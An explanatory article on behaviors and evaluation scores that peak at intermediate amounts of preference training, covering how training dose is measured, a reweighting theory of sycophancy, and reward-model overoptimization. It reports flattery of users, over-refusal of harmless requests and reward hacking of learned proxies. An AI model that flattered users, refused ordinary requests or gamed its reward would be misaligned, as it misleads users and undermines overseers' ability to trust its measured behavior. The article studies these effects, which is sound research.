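# Safety-relevant behaviors that peak at intermediate amounts of preference training

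## What it means for a behavior to peak during preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgments about which of two answers is better. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and it does much to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. Developers often measure its effect by testing the model before and after. Some behaviors that matter for safety, such as refusing harmless requests or giving way to a user who is wrong, may become more common early in this training and less common later, and a before-and-after test cannot detect that rise and fall. Whether such peaks exist, and for which behaviors, depends partly on how one defines a peak.

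### From example answers to preferences

Most developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training then follows one of two main routes.

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give each answer a score $r$. It usually does so under the Bradley-Terry assumption, on which the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

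$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(y_2) - r(y_1)}}.$$

When two answers have equal reward-model scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty equal to $\beta$ times the distance the language model has moved from where it started. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those it was trained on.

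Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that, at the optimum of the RLHF objective, an answer's reward is tied to how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did. DPO can therefore train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO and RLHF have the same objective in theory, but in practice they take the model through different intermediate states, and whether a behavior peaks depends on those states.

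### Three ways to count the dose

The dose is the amount of preference training a model has received. To see how a behavior depends on the dose, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and test each one. They measure the dose in at least three ways.

The simplest way to measure the amount of preference training is to count steps, where each step is one update of the model's weights. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested models after 50 steps of RLHF and then at every hundredth step from 100 to 1,000, using a single run for each model size and the same feedback data throughout. They chose to vary the number of steps because earlier work had found that the amount of RLHF alone could change a model's results on tests of personality, political preference and harm. But steps vary in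 how far they move the model, which depends partly on the learning rate. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, retrained the open model Olmo 3 7B with a learning rate of 0.00008 for SFT and 0.000001 for DPO, an eightyfold difference.

The amount of preference training can also be measured by the number of comparisons. In DPO the model trains on the comparisons themselves, so more pairs means more training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, varied the number of pairs and found that scores on AlpacaEval (a test of chat quality) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) rose up to around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data hurt or did nothing. In RLHF the comparisons go into the reward model, and the language model may never train on them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that four times as many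 comparisons gave a substantially better final model, while four passes over the same comparisons changed nothing. More comparisons in RLHF therefore improve the target, which is different from training more towards a given target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the number of comparisons and the distance traveled as separate quantities, and models the distance at which true quality starts to fall as depending on the number of comparisons.

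That distance is the remaining count. The KL divergence of the trained model $\pi$ from the starting model $\pi_0$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

KL divergence measures how far the model has changed. The trained model writes answers, and the divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is now than it was at the start. An unchanged model scores zero. If every answer the model writes is twice as probable as before, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Steps and comparisons instead measure what went into changing the model. During reinforcement learning, KL divergence grows with the number of steps, though not in proportion.

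### Why a dose does not carry over

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods, although it gives clean trends within one method. A behavior that peaks at 6 nats under one method need not peak at 6 nats under another. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which leaves the weights alone, samples $n$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n has an exact divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats for a thousand samples. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for a comparable improvement, and it also needed more before quality began to fall. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, which adds divergence without changing anything of interest, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great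 deal.

Values of the penalty setting $\beta$ aren't comparable across training setups either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods at seven values of $\beta$. Under the same settings, their smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, ended much further from its starting point than the larger ones, and one of the methods, IPO, generally kept models closer to their starting points than DPO did. The definition of $\beta$ also varies between papers. In the DPO literature $\beta$ multiplies the penalty, so a larger value holds the model closer to its start. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, divide the penalty by $\beta$, so a larger value lets the model move further. They vary training pressure by checkpoint,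 by $\beta$ and by the share of flipped preference labels, and note that these orderings hold within one training setup but don't provide a common scale across methods.

Studies also measure distance from different starting models. Gao and colleagues measured from a model that had already been through SFT. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had no SFT stage on example answers and measured from the model at the start of reinforcement learning. The same distance in the two studies can therefore correspond to very different behavior.

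A turning point, the amount of preference training at which a curve changes direction, is specific to the procedure that produced the curve. The curve's shape might still carry over to other procedures.

### Five shapes and one misleading subtraction

Suppose a developer saves five checkpoints of a run and gives each the same 1,000 harmless requests. The table shows made-up refusal rates, in percent, for five such runs. With 1,000 requests, sampling noise is roughly one or two percentage points.

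| Shape | Step 0 | Step 250 | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 | Last minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 10 | 16 | 23 | 29 | 34 | +24 |
| Plateau | 10 | 22 | 30 | 31 | 30 | +20 |
| Peak | 10 | 24 | 38 | 22 | 10 | 0 |
| Trough | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Oscillation | 10 | 24 | 9 | 25 | 10 | 0 |

A rise continues to the end of the measured range. A plateau is a rise that levels off; the drop from 31 to 30 is within noise, so it does not count as a fall. A peak, or inverted U, is a rise followed, within the measured range, by a fall larger than noise explains. A trough is the reverse, a fall followed by a rise. An oscillation changes direction more than once, which suggests an unstable training run more than a best or worst amount of preference training.

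The last column shows the change from the start of training to the end, which is zero for the peak, the trough and the oscillation. In the peak row, the model at step 500 refuses 38% of harmless requests, nearly four times the starting rate, but someone who tested only the first and last models would conclude that preference training had no effect on over-refusal. In the trough row, they would reach the same conclusion and miss the best model of the run. Whether a behavior peaks also depends on how long training runs. If the developer had stopped at step 500, the peak row would show only a rise.

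In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar peak in models trained to summarize Reddit posts. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a reference summary. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. They then got worse as they moved further from the starting model, so testing only at the end of the pass would miss the peak.

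### Stages are not doses

Public releases rarely include checkpoints saved partway through a run. More often they include one model per stage, where a stage is a block of training with its own data and objective: one model after SFT, one after DPO and one after a final round of reinforcement learning. These three models look a lot like three doses of the same training. Ettinger and colleagues report the following scores, among others, for the Instruct versions of Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters and Olmo 3.1 at 32 billion.

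| Test | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: final | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

AlpacaEval and PopQA scores rise and then fall at both model sizes. The safety score rises slightly and then falls in the smaller model, but dips in the larger one. None of these patterns can be read as a peak in preference training, because nearly everything changes between the columns.

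The SFT stage drew on 2,152,112 prompts and the DPO stage on 259,922, in a different mixture. The SFT set included about 228,000 prompts on using software tools and 311,000 verifiable reasoning problems, and the DPO set had neither. The developers added multi-turn conversations for DPO. In the chat data, they dropped pairs whose two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, to keep the model concise. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains on chat, math and code, and much of its reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct, with no human preference involved. If AlpacaEval falls by ten points over that stage, the new objective is a more plausible explanation than too much preference training, because the stage contains little preference training.

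The developers also selected these models at several stages. They picked the DPO checkpoint partly on what they call "vibe tests", ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates, and kept the result they liked best on scores, length and feel. This selection makes the released models a poor sample of points along one curve. In another experiment, the same team varied only the number of DPO pairs, and AlpacaEval scores peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Both results look like an inverted U on the same benchmark, but only the experiment with the pairs tests the effect of the amount of preference training.

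Treating successive training stages as increasing doses fails more obviously across model families. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the public checkpoints of several open models, including OLMo 2, which goes through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, and Apertus 1.5, which goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a further alignment stage. The second dose would be DPO in OLMo 2 and reinforcement learning in Apertus 1.5. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, compares 21 released checkpoints from seven lineages under the labels Base, SFT and Aligned, but "Aligned" means DPO in four lineages and various kinds of reinforcement learning in the other three.

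*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) compared preference-training algorithms on a synthetic preference dataset and found that they led to different values in the trained model even when the data was held constant. Switching algorithms between two checkpoints is therefore a change of treatment in itself.

Stage comparisons are still useful. They show someone choosing which released model to deploy how the SFT version differs from the final one, and a reversal between stages is a good reason to examine what happens within them. That requires checkpoints from within a stage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the training of OLMo 2 1B and saved a model every 1,000 updates during SFT, every 500 during DPO and every 200 during reinforcement learning. The DPO checkpoints form a series with increasing amounts of preference training, while across the combined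 series from all three stages, the type of training changes too.

### When a peak counts as established

A peak is established when one training procedure shows a rise and a fall, each beyond noise, and both recur in repeated runs.

A peak is measured within one procedure, meaning that the starting model, data and objective stay the same and only the amount of preference training varies. The models compared can be checkpoints from a single run, or the final models of separate runs that differ in one setting, such as the number of preference pairs or the strength of the penalty. These two designs measure slightly different things. Many runs lower the learning rate as they go, so a model halfway through a long run differs slightly from the final model of a run planned to be half as long.

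For a behavior to count as peaking, both the rise and the fall in its score must be larger than the noise. A highest score at an intermediate checkpoint is not enough, because noise alone can produce one. If a behavior never changes and is measured at five checkpoints with independent noise, the highest score will fall on one of the three inner checkpoints three times out of five.

Repetition means training again with a new seed, the random starting value that sets things like the order of the data, rather than testing the same model again. The 7B scores in the Olmo table are averages over three evaluation runs, which reduces variance from the model's non-determinism but doesn't show what a second training run would do. The turning point need not fall on the same step in each training run. It helps to look at each run separately, because averaging one that peaks at step 250 with another that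 peaks at step 750 can produce two humps or a broad plateau that neither run had.

This standard is demanding. Large training runs are expensive to repeat, so some results will fail to meet it only because nobody paid for a second run. A clear rise and fall in a single run is still good evidence about that run and a good reason to repeat it.

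## How optimizing a single reward can raise a behavior and then lower it

A behavior can become more common and then less common during training even when the reward and the data stay fixed. This happens when answers that show the behavior earn more reward than the model's average answer early in training, but less than the best answers it can give. A simple idealization of preference training makes this condition precise and shows which behaviors cannot peak.

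### Training as reweighting

The RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, has an exact solution if we ignore how a neural network stores its answers and treat the probability of each answer to a prompt as a number we can set freely. The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$p_t(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{t\, r(y)}}{Z(t)}, \qquad Z(t) = \sum_{y} p_0(y)\, e^{t\, r(y)}.$$

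Dividing by $Z(t)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The strength $t$ equals $1/\beta$, so a weaker penalty means a larger $t$. At $t = 0$ the language model is unchanged. If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e^t$ times what it was at $t = 0$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its theory of sycophancy on this distribution. Shapira and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO aim to approximate it, and do so when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

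Taking the logarithm of $p_t(y)$ and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log p_t(y) = r(y) - \bar r(t),$$

where $\bar r(t)$ is the mean reward of the answers the model gives at strength $t$. An answer becomes more common as long as its reward is above the current mean.

The mean reward also changes, at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current model. Variance is never negative, so the mean never falls. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), which applies the same reweighting to diffusion models, shows that the mean rises continuously towards the highest reward available. An answer whose reward starts below the mean therefore becomes less likely from the beginning, and an answer with the highest reward never becomes less likely. Any answer in between becomes more likely until the mean reaches its reward, and less likely from then on.

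Nothing stops the decline short of zero. Dierking and colleagues prove that if the best answer in a group $B$ falls short of the top reward by $\Delta$, the group's share is at most

$$\frac{p_0(B)}{p_0(A)}\, e^{-t\Delta},$$

where $A$ is the set of answers with the top reward.

### From single answers to behaviors

A behavior such as flattery covers many answers with different rewards. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behavior and 0 if it does not, so that the average of $g$ is the behavior's frequency. Adding up the changes in all the individual answers gives

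$$\frac{d}{dt}\, \mathbb{E}_t[g] = \sum_y g(y)\, p_t(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r(t)\bigr) = \mathrm{Cov}_t(g, r).$$

The frequency of a behavior changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward under the current model. Shapira and colleagues prove this for any bounded measure of behavior, so it also covers graded scores. For a yes-or-no behavior with frequency $P$, the covariance is

$$P(1-P) \times \bigl(\text{mean reward with the behavior} - \text{mean reward without it}\bigr).$$

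The behavior becomes more common as long as answers that show it get a higher average reward than answers that don't. The change is slow when the behavior is very rare or nearly universal, because the factor $P(1-P)$ is then close to zero.

The average reward for answers with the behavior and the average for answers without it can both shift during training, because the mix of answers in each group changes. If every answer with the behavior earned one reward and every answer without it earned another, the difference between the averages would be constant, and the behavior's frequency could only move in one direction. So for a single prompt, the frequency can peak only if the answers earn at least three different rewards.

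### An example with three answers

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak essay, and the language model can give a blunt, truthful answer (reward 0), a flattering answer (reward 1), or a polished, truthful answer (reward 1.5). At the start, it gives these answers 70%, 29% and 1% of the time. The table shows how the shares change as the optimization strength increases. All the numbers are invented.

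| Strength $t$ | Blunt (%) | Flattering (%) | Polished (%) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 45.7 | 51.4 | 2.9 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 70.4 | 6.6 | 0.80 |
| 3.3 | 7.0 | 78.8 | 14.2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 69.6 | 29.2 | 1.13 |
| 8.5 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 70.7 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 83.7 | 1.42 |

Flattery peaks at about 79% near $t = 3.3$ and falls to about 16% by $t = 10$. It starts to fall when the mean reward reaches 1, the reward of a flattering answer. This happens when $0.005\, e^{1.5t} = 0.70$, so $t = \ln(140)/1.5 \approx 3.29$. The KL divergence from the starting model is about 1.0 nat at the peak and 3.6 nats at $t = 10$.

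Flattery earns the same reward throughout training, but the average reward of the other answers rises. At the start, nearly all the answers that don't flatter are blunt, and their average reward is 0.02. By the time flattery peaks, two thirds of them are polished, and their average reward is 1. Training therefore mostly replaces blunt answers with flattery at first, then replaces flattery with polished, honest answers.

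At about $t = 8.5$, the flattering share is back at its starting value of 29%, although about 70% of the model's answers have changed from blunt to polished.

Now take away the polished answer and rescale the other two starting shares to add up to one. The flattering share becomes

$$\frac{0.29\, e^t}{0.70 + 0.29\, e^t},$$

which only rises. It is 92% at $t = 3.3$ and 99.99% at $t = 10$. So whether flattery peaks depends on a kind of answer that the model gave once in a hundred times before training.

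The peak also comes later when that answer starts out rarer. If polished answers start at 0.01% instead of 1%, with flattery making up the difference, the peak moves to about $t = 6.4$ and reaches about 99%. Flattery is still at 95% at $t = 10$, so someone who stopped there could easily mistake the curve for a plateau.

### A peak without an error in the reward

Flattery would peak in this example even if the reward model had learned users' preferences perfectly, with polished honesty valued most and flattery preferred to bluntness. Average reward can keep rising while flattery rises and then falls. A peak in a behavior is therefore no evidence that the reward model is wrong.

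Unlike a peak in a behavior, a peak in true quality requires the learned reward to differ from true quality. If the two match, expected quality equals the mean reward, which never falls as optimization increases. Overoptimization is the case where true quality falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

Errors in a reward model don't always make quality decline under optimization; the shape of the curve depends on which answers the errors favor. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every answer's score. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by that ranking cannot cause a systematic decline. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study rewards equal to true quality plus random error. If the error is Gaussian and unrelated to quality, choosing the best-scoring answer from a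 larger sample never lowers average quality. If extreme errors are common enough, then as the sample grows, the highest scores eventually carry no information about quality and the benefit of selection disappears. If Gaussian errors are largest for bad answers, choosing from a very large sample can do worse than picking at random.

### What a measurement at the start can predict

The covariance at the start of training predicts only the direction in which the behavior first changes. In the example it is about 0.20, which correctly predicts that flattery will rise at first. It does not predict the later fall, because the polished answers are too rare at the start to affect it much. Shapira and colleagues' result on the starting covariance guarantees an increase only up to some unspecified optimization strength.

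They also construct a case with the same form as the example, in which agreeing answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, except for a rare few that earn more than 1. Weak optimization makes agreement more common than it was at the start, and strong optimization makes it less common.

Their criterion for this reversal compares the model with its starting point. In the essay example, flattery peaks at $t = 3.3$, but the comparison doesn't change sign until $t = 8.5$, when flattery drops below its starting level of 29%. Between these two points, flattery is falling but still above its starting level. A developer has to measure the covariance on the current model to find out whether flattery is rising or falling.

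### Best-of-n, and curves that turn more than once

Best-of-n sampling produces the same kind of peak, but it works by rank. With $n$ samples, the selected answer is flattering when none of the samples is polished and at least one is flattering, which has probability

$$0.99^n - 0.70^n.$$

This rises from 29% at $n = 1$ to 88% at $n = 10$, then falls to 37% at $n = 100$. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, not their size. If the polished answer earned 1.01 instead of 1.5, the best-of-n curve would stay the same, but the peak under exponential reweighting would move from $t = 3.3$ to about 8.8.

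*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as selection on a learned reward gets stronger: it can improve throughout, decline throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. For a softened version of best-of-n, the paper places the turning point where the covariance between true quality and the learned reward's ranking is zero. The same condition marks the peak in the essay example.

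The curve can also turn more than once, contrary to their claim that it turns at most once for any bounded measure of quality. If the example also includes a brilliantly written flattering answer with reward 2, which the model gives once in 100,000 times at the start, total flattery still peaks at 79%, then falls to about 25% near $t = 10.3$ and rises again towards 100%. Their proof wrongly applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength.

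Gui and colleagues prove a result for best-of-n that avoids this problem. If we rank the answers from lowest to highest learned reward and plot their true quality in that order, the best-of-n curve cannot turn more often than this plot does. If the plot has one peak, the curve has at most one. The same reasoning applies to the frequency of a behavior. In the original example, flattery occupies only the middle of the ranking, so its frequency can peak only once. The brilliant flattering answer puts some flattery at the very top, which allows another turn.

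The reversal can also lie beyond the range anyone has tested. With $n$ samples, best-of-n depends mostly on the top $1/n$ of the ranking, so a fault confined to the top 0.1% has little effect until $n$ is around a thousand. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, one case with mildly heavy-tailed errors was still improving at 512 samples, although their theory predicts that it will eventually decline.

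Whether performance declines with more optimization depends on the selection rule as well as the reward. Ordinary best-of-$n$ can get worse as $n$ grows when the learned and true rewards disagree, but *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a regularized form whose performance doesn't decline.

### How well real training fits

The best-of-n formula is exact, but exponential reweighting only approximates what happens when a language model is trained. Strictly, the reweighting formula describes the final models of separate runs with different penalty strengths, so applying it to the checkpoints of one run is a further assumption.

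Some evidence suggests that the assumption is useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a closely related equation for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the group. In this equation, the log-odds of a behavior rise in proportion to its reward advantage within the group. The developers fitted the equation's constant on a single run, then predicted the gain in each component of the reward across 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. This is good support for the general picture, but it doesn't test whether the equation can predict the point at which a behavior stops rising and starts to fall, because it covers only how much rewards rise.

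Rare answers are where real training is likely to depart furthest from the formula, and in the essay example the peak depends on a rare answer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) derives how probabilities change under ordinary policy-gradient training when each answer has its own adjustable parameter. Without a KL penalty, and with $s$ for training time, the rate is

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log p(y) = p(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr) - \sum_z p(z)^2\,\bigl(r(z) - \bar r\bigr).$$

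The sum is the same for every answer, so answers differ only in their advantage over the mean, which is now multiplied by the answer's own probability. A rare answer therefore gets little benefit from a high reward. At the start of the essay example, exponential reweighting makes the polished answer grow faster in relative terms than the flattering one, at rates of 1.20 and 0.70. Under the policy gradient the order reverses, with rates of 0.10 for the polished answer and 0.29 for the flattering one. When flattery reaches 79%, polished answers are still at about 1%, compared with 14% under reweighting. Flattery eventually falls, but only after passing 99%, and the run would have to be hundreds of times longer than it took to reach 79%, so few developers would see the fall.

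Finite sampling makes this worse because training can only reward answers that it samples. If it draws eight answers per prompt, there is a 92% chance that none of them is polished. The Beam developers likewise expect reward to level off at the reward for the best answer the model can produce in a limited number of tries.

The preference data has the same weakness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that the achievable gain in true reward grows at most with the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. In that analysis, comparisons provide no information about answers that don't appear in them. A reward model trained without polished answers may not score them above flattery.

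The effect of shared parameters is harder to predict. A language model's parameters affect many answers at once, so training that rewards polished answers to essay questions may also make polished answers more common on other prompts, long before sampling would have found them there. This could make a behavior peak earlier. It could also make the behavior fall for reasons unrelated to reward on the prompts a developer is testing.

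Changes during training can also reverse a behavior's trend. Some developers collect new comparisons partway through and retrain the reward model. If the new raters dislike flattery, the retrained model will reward it less, and flattery will decline. A behavior can also peak at different optimization strengths on different prompts, so averaging over prompts can distort a curve just as averaging over runs can.

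A developer with saved checkpoints can check whether a behavior peaked because better answers overtook it. At each checkpoint, they sample answers to the same prompts, score them with the reward model used in training, and compute the covariance between the behavior and the reward. If better answers did overtake it, the covariance should go from positive to negative near the peak, and the answers that replace the behavior should have higher rewards. If the behavior declines while the covariance is still positive, something else is causing the decline.

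## Evaluation scores that rise and then fall as a learned reward is optimized

The best-measured peaks in preference training are in quality scores. Researchers optimize a language model against a learned reward, called the proxy reward, and score its answers with a separate judge they trust more. The judge's score is called the gold reward. As optimization continues, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward often rises and then falls.

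### An experiment with a model in place of people

Tracing such a curve with human judges is expensive because neighboring checkpoints differ so little that detecting each difference takes many comparisons. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, and treated its judgments as the gold standard. They sampled pairs of answers from a language model and used the gold model to label the better answer in each pair, producing 100,000 comparisons. They held back 10% of these for validation and trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

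The gold model always labeled the answer it scored higher as preferred, so the labels contained no random disagreement. Any mistakes in a proxy came from its limited size, limited data or training method.

Gao and colleagues optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning with PPO, usually with no KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the starting model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 1 therefore means that the average answer is one standard deviation better than at the start.

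### Two formulas and where they peak

The results are easiest to describe using the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, because reward should at first grow linearly with $d$. Bai and colleagues explain that a small change to the model raises the reward in proportion to the change, but raises the KL divergence in proportion to the square of the change. They observed a roughly linear relationship for much of their own RLHF training.

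For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ mostly determines how fast the gold score improves early on, and $b$ how strongly further optimization reduces that improvement. Both coefficients differ between methods. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different forms. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite, but a version with a finite slope extrapolated worse.

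Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \text{with a gold score of } \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

One caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b - b\log d$, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad \text{with a gold score of } b\,e^{a/b - 1}.$$

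Suppose that best-of-n has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ (both invented). The peak is at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats of KL divergence, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples.

| Samples $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Someone who stopped at 1,000 samples would report a plateau. At 60,000 samples, the gold score is only 7% below its peak, and it would not return to zero until about 200 billion samples.

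With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, also invented, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 0.90, where $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ and the KL divergence is about 20 nats. It falls to 0.39 at 100 nats and to zero at 148. Whatever the coefficients, the formulas imply that the gold score returns to its starting value at 4 times the KL divergence of its peak for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

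Because of the exponential, the peak in reinforcement learning is hard to predict from the early part of a run. Lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, but at 5 nats the gold scores are still close, at 0.76 and 0.85. The same change moves the best-of-n peak in the earlier example only from 6.25 nats to 11.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the formulas extrapolate. They chose the best-of-n formula before they had data beyond 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. They fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked them against the rest, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. They couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

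### Why random error in the proxy is not enough

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Its simplest version, regressional Goodhart, needs nothing more than random error. Let the proxy score be $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the gold score and $Z$ is independent noise, and let both be normally distributed. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \bigl(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

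High proxy scores come partly from quality and partly from noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, an answer with a proxy score two points above average has an expected quality one point above average. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the expected quality is half a point above average.

The fraction at the end of the formula is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Random error of this kind makes the gold score fall short of the proxy score, but it never makes the gold score decline. Khalaf and colleagues connect overoptimization to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. That comparison explains why proxy scores are too high after selection, but it doesn't by itself explain why quality gets worse.

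A different kind of error must therefore explain the observed decline, such as the heavy-tailed or quality-dependent errors discussed earlier. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, where optimization pushes the model towards answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers are better in the training comparisons, but few are over 300 words. The proxy learns to score longer answers higher. Optimization first improves answers that were too short by lengthening them, then produces 1,000-word answers that the proxy still rates highly but a reader would not. In other experiments in the same setting, Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

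On this interpretation of the fitted curves, regressional error lowers the coefficient $a$, and extremal error is mostly responsible for $b$. The experiment did not vary the two kinds of error separately.

### What moves the turning point

The size of the reward model has the clearest effect. With 90,000 training comparisons and the same language model throughout, larger reward models had smaller values of $b$ for both methods. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every reward model size. According to the formula, lowering $b$ while $a$ stays the same makes the peak later and higher.

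Gold scores also improved with more data above about 2,000 comparisons, and larger proxies generally improved faster. With fewer comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The coefficients changed less regularly as data increased.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold scores of language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy faster and so peak earlier. The larger model started from a higher score and gained less, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same as the smaller model's. Comparing only two sizes gives weak evidence that model size generally matters little, although a second comparison with a much larger proxy gave a similar result.

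In this experiment, the KL penalty that most developers use to prevent overoptimization worked only as a form of early stopping. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but a strong penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence. The penalty would not move the point where the gold score starts to fall, but a run that settled before that point would show only a rise and a plateau. The penalty also increased the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

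Gao and colleagues warn that their result on the penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the training settings that developers choose. They mostly used default settings for PPO, and say that other settings might produce different trends. PPO itself also limits how much the model changes in each update, and they don't know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did.

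Collecting new comparisons during training should move the peak too. Suppose a developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal parts and trains a new reward model before each part. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k).$$

The peak then moves to $k$ times its previous distance. In the example above, two rounds instead of one would move it from 20 nats to 80 and double the gold score at the peak. Gao and colleagues point out that the calculation can't hold for large $k$, and they did not test it. Bai and colleagues have evidence that the predicted direction is right. They trained two models on equally large sets of comparisons. One set contained only answers from early models, and the other also included answers from later, more optimized models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed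 set.

### Checks against people and correct answers

Bai and colleagues also looked for overoptimization without a gold model. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model (their term for a reward model) on each half. They then optimized language models against one and scored the answers with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the preference model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one. Larger preference models were more robust.

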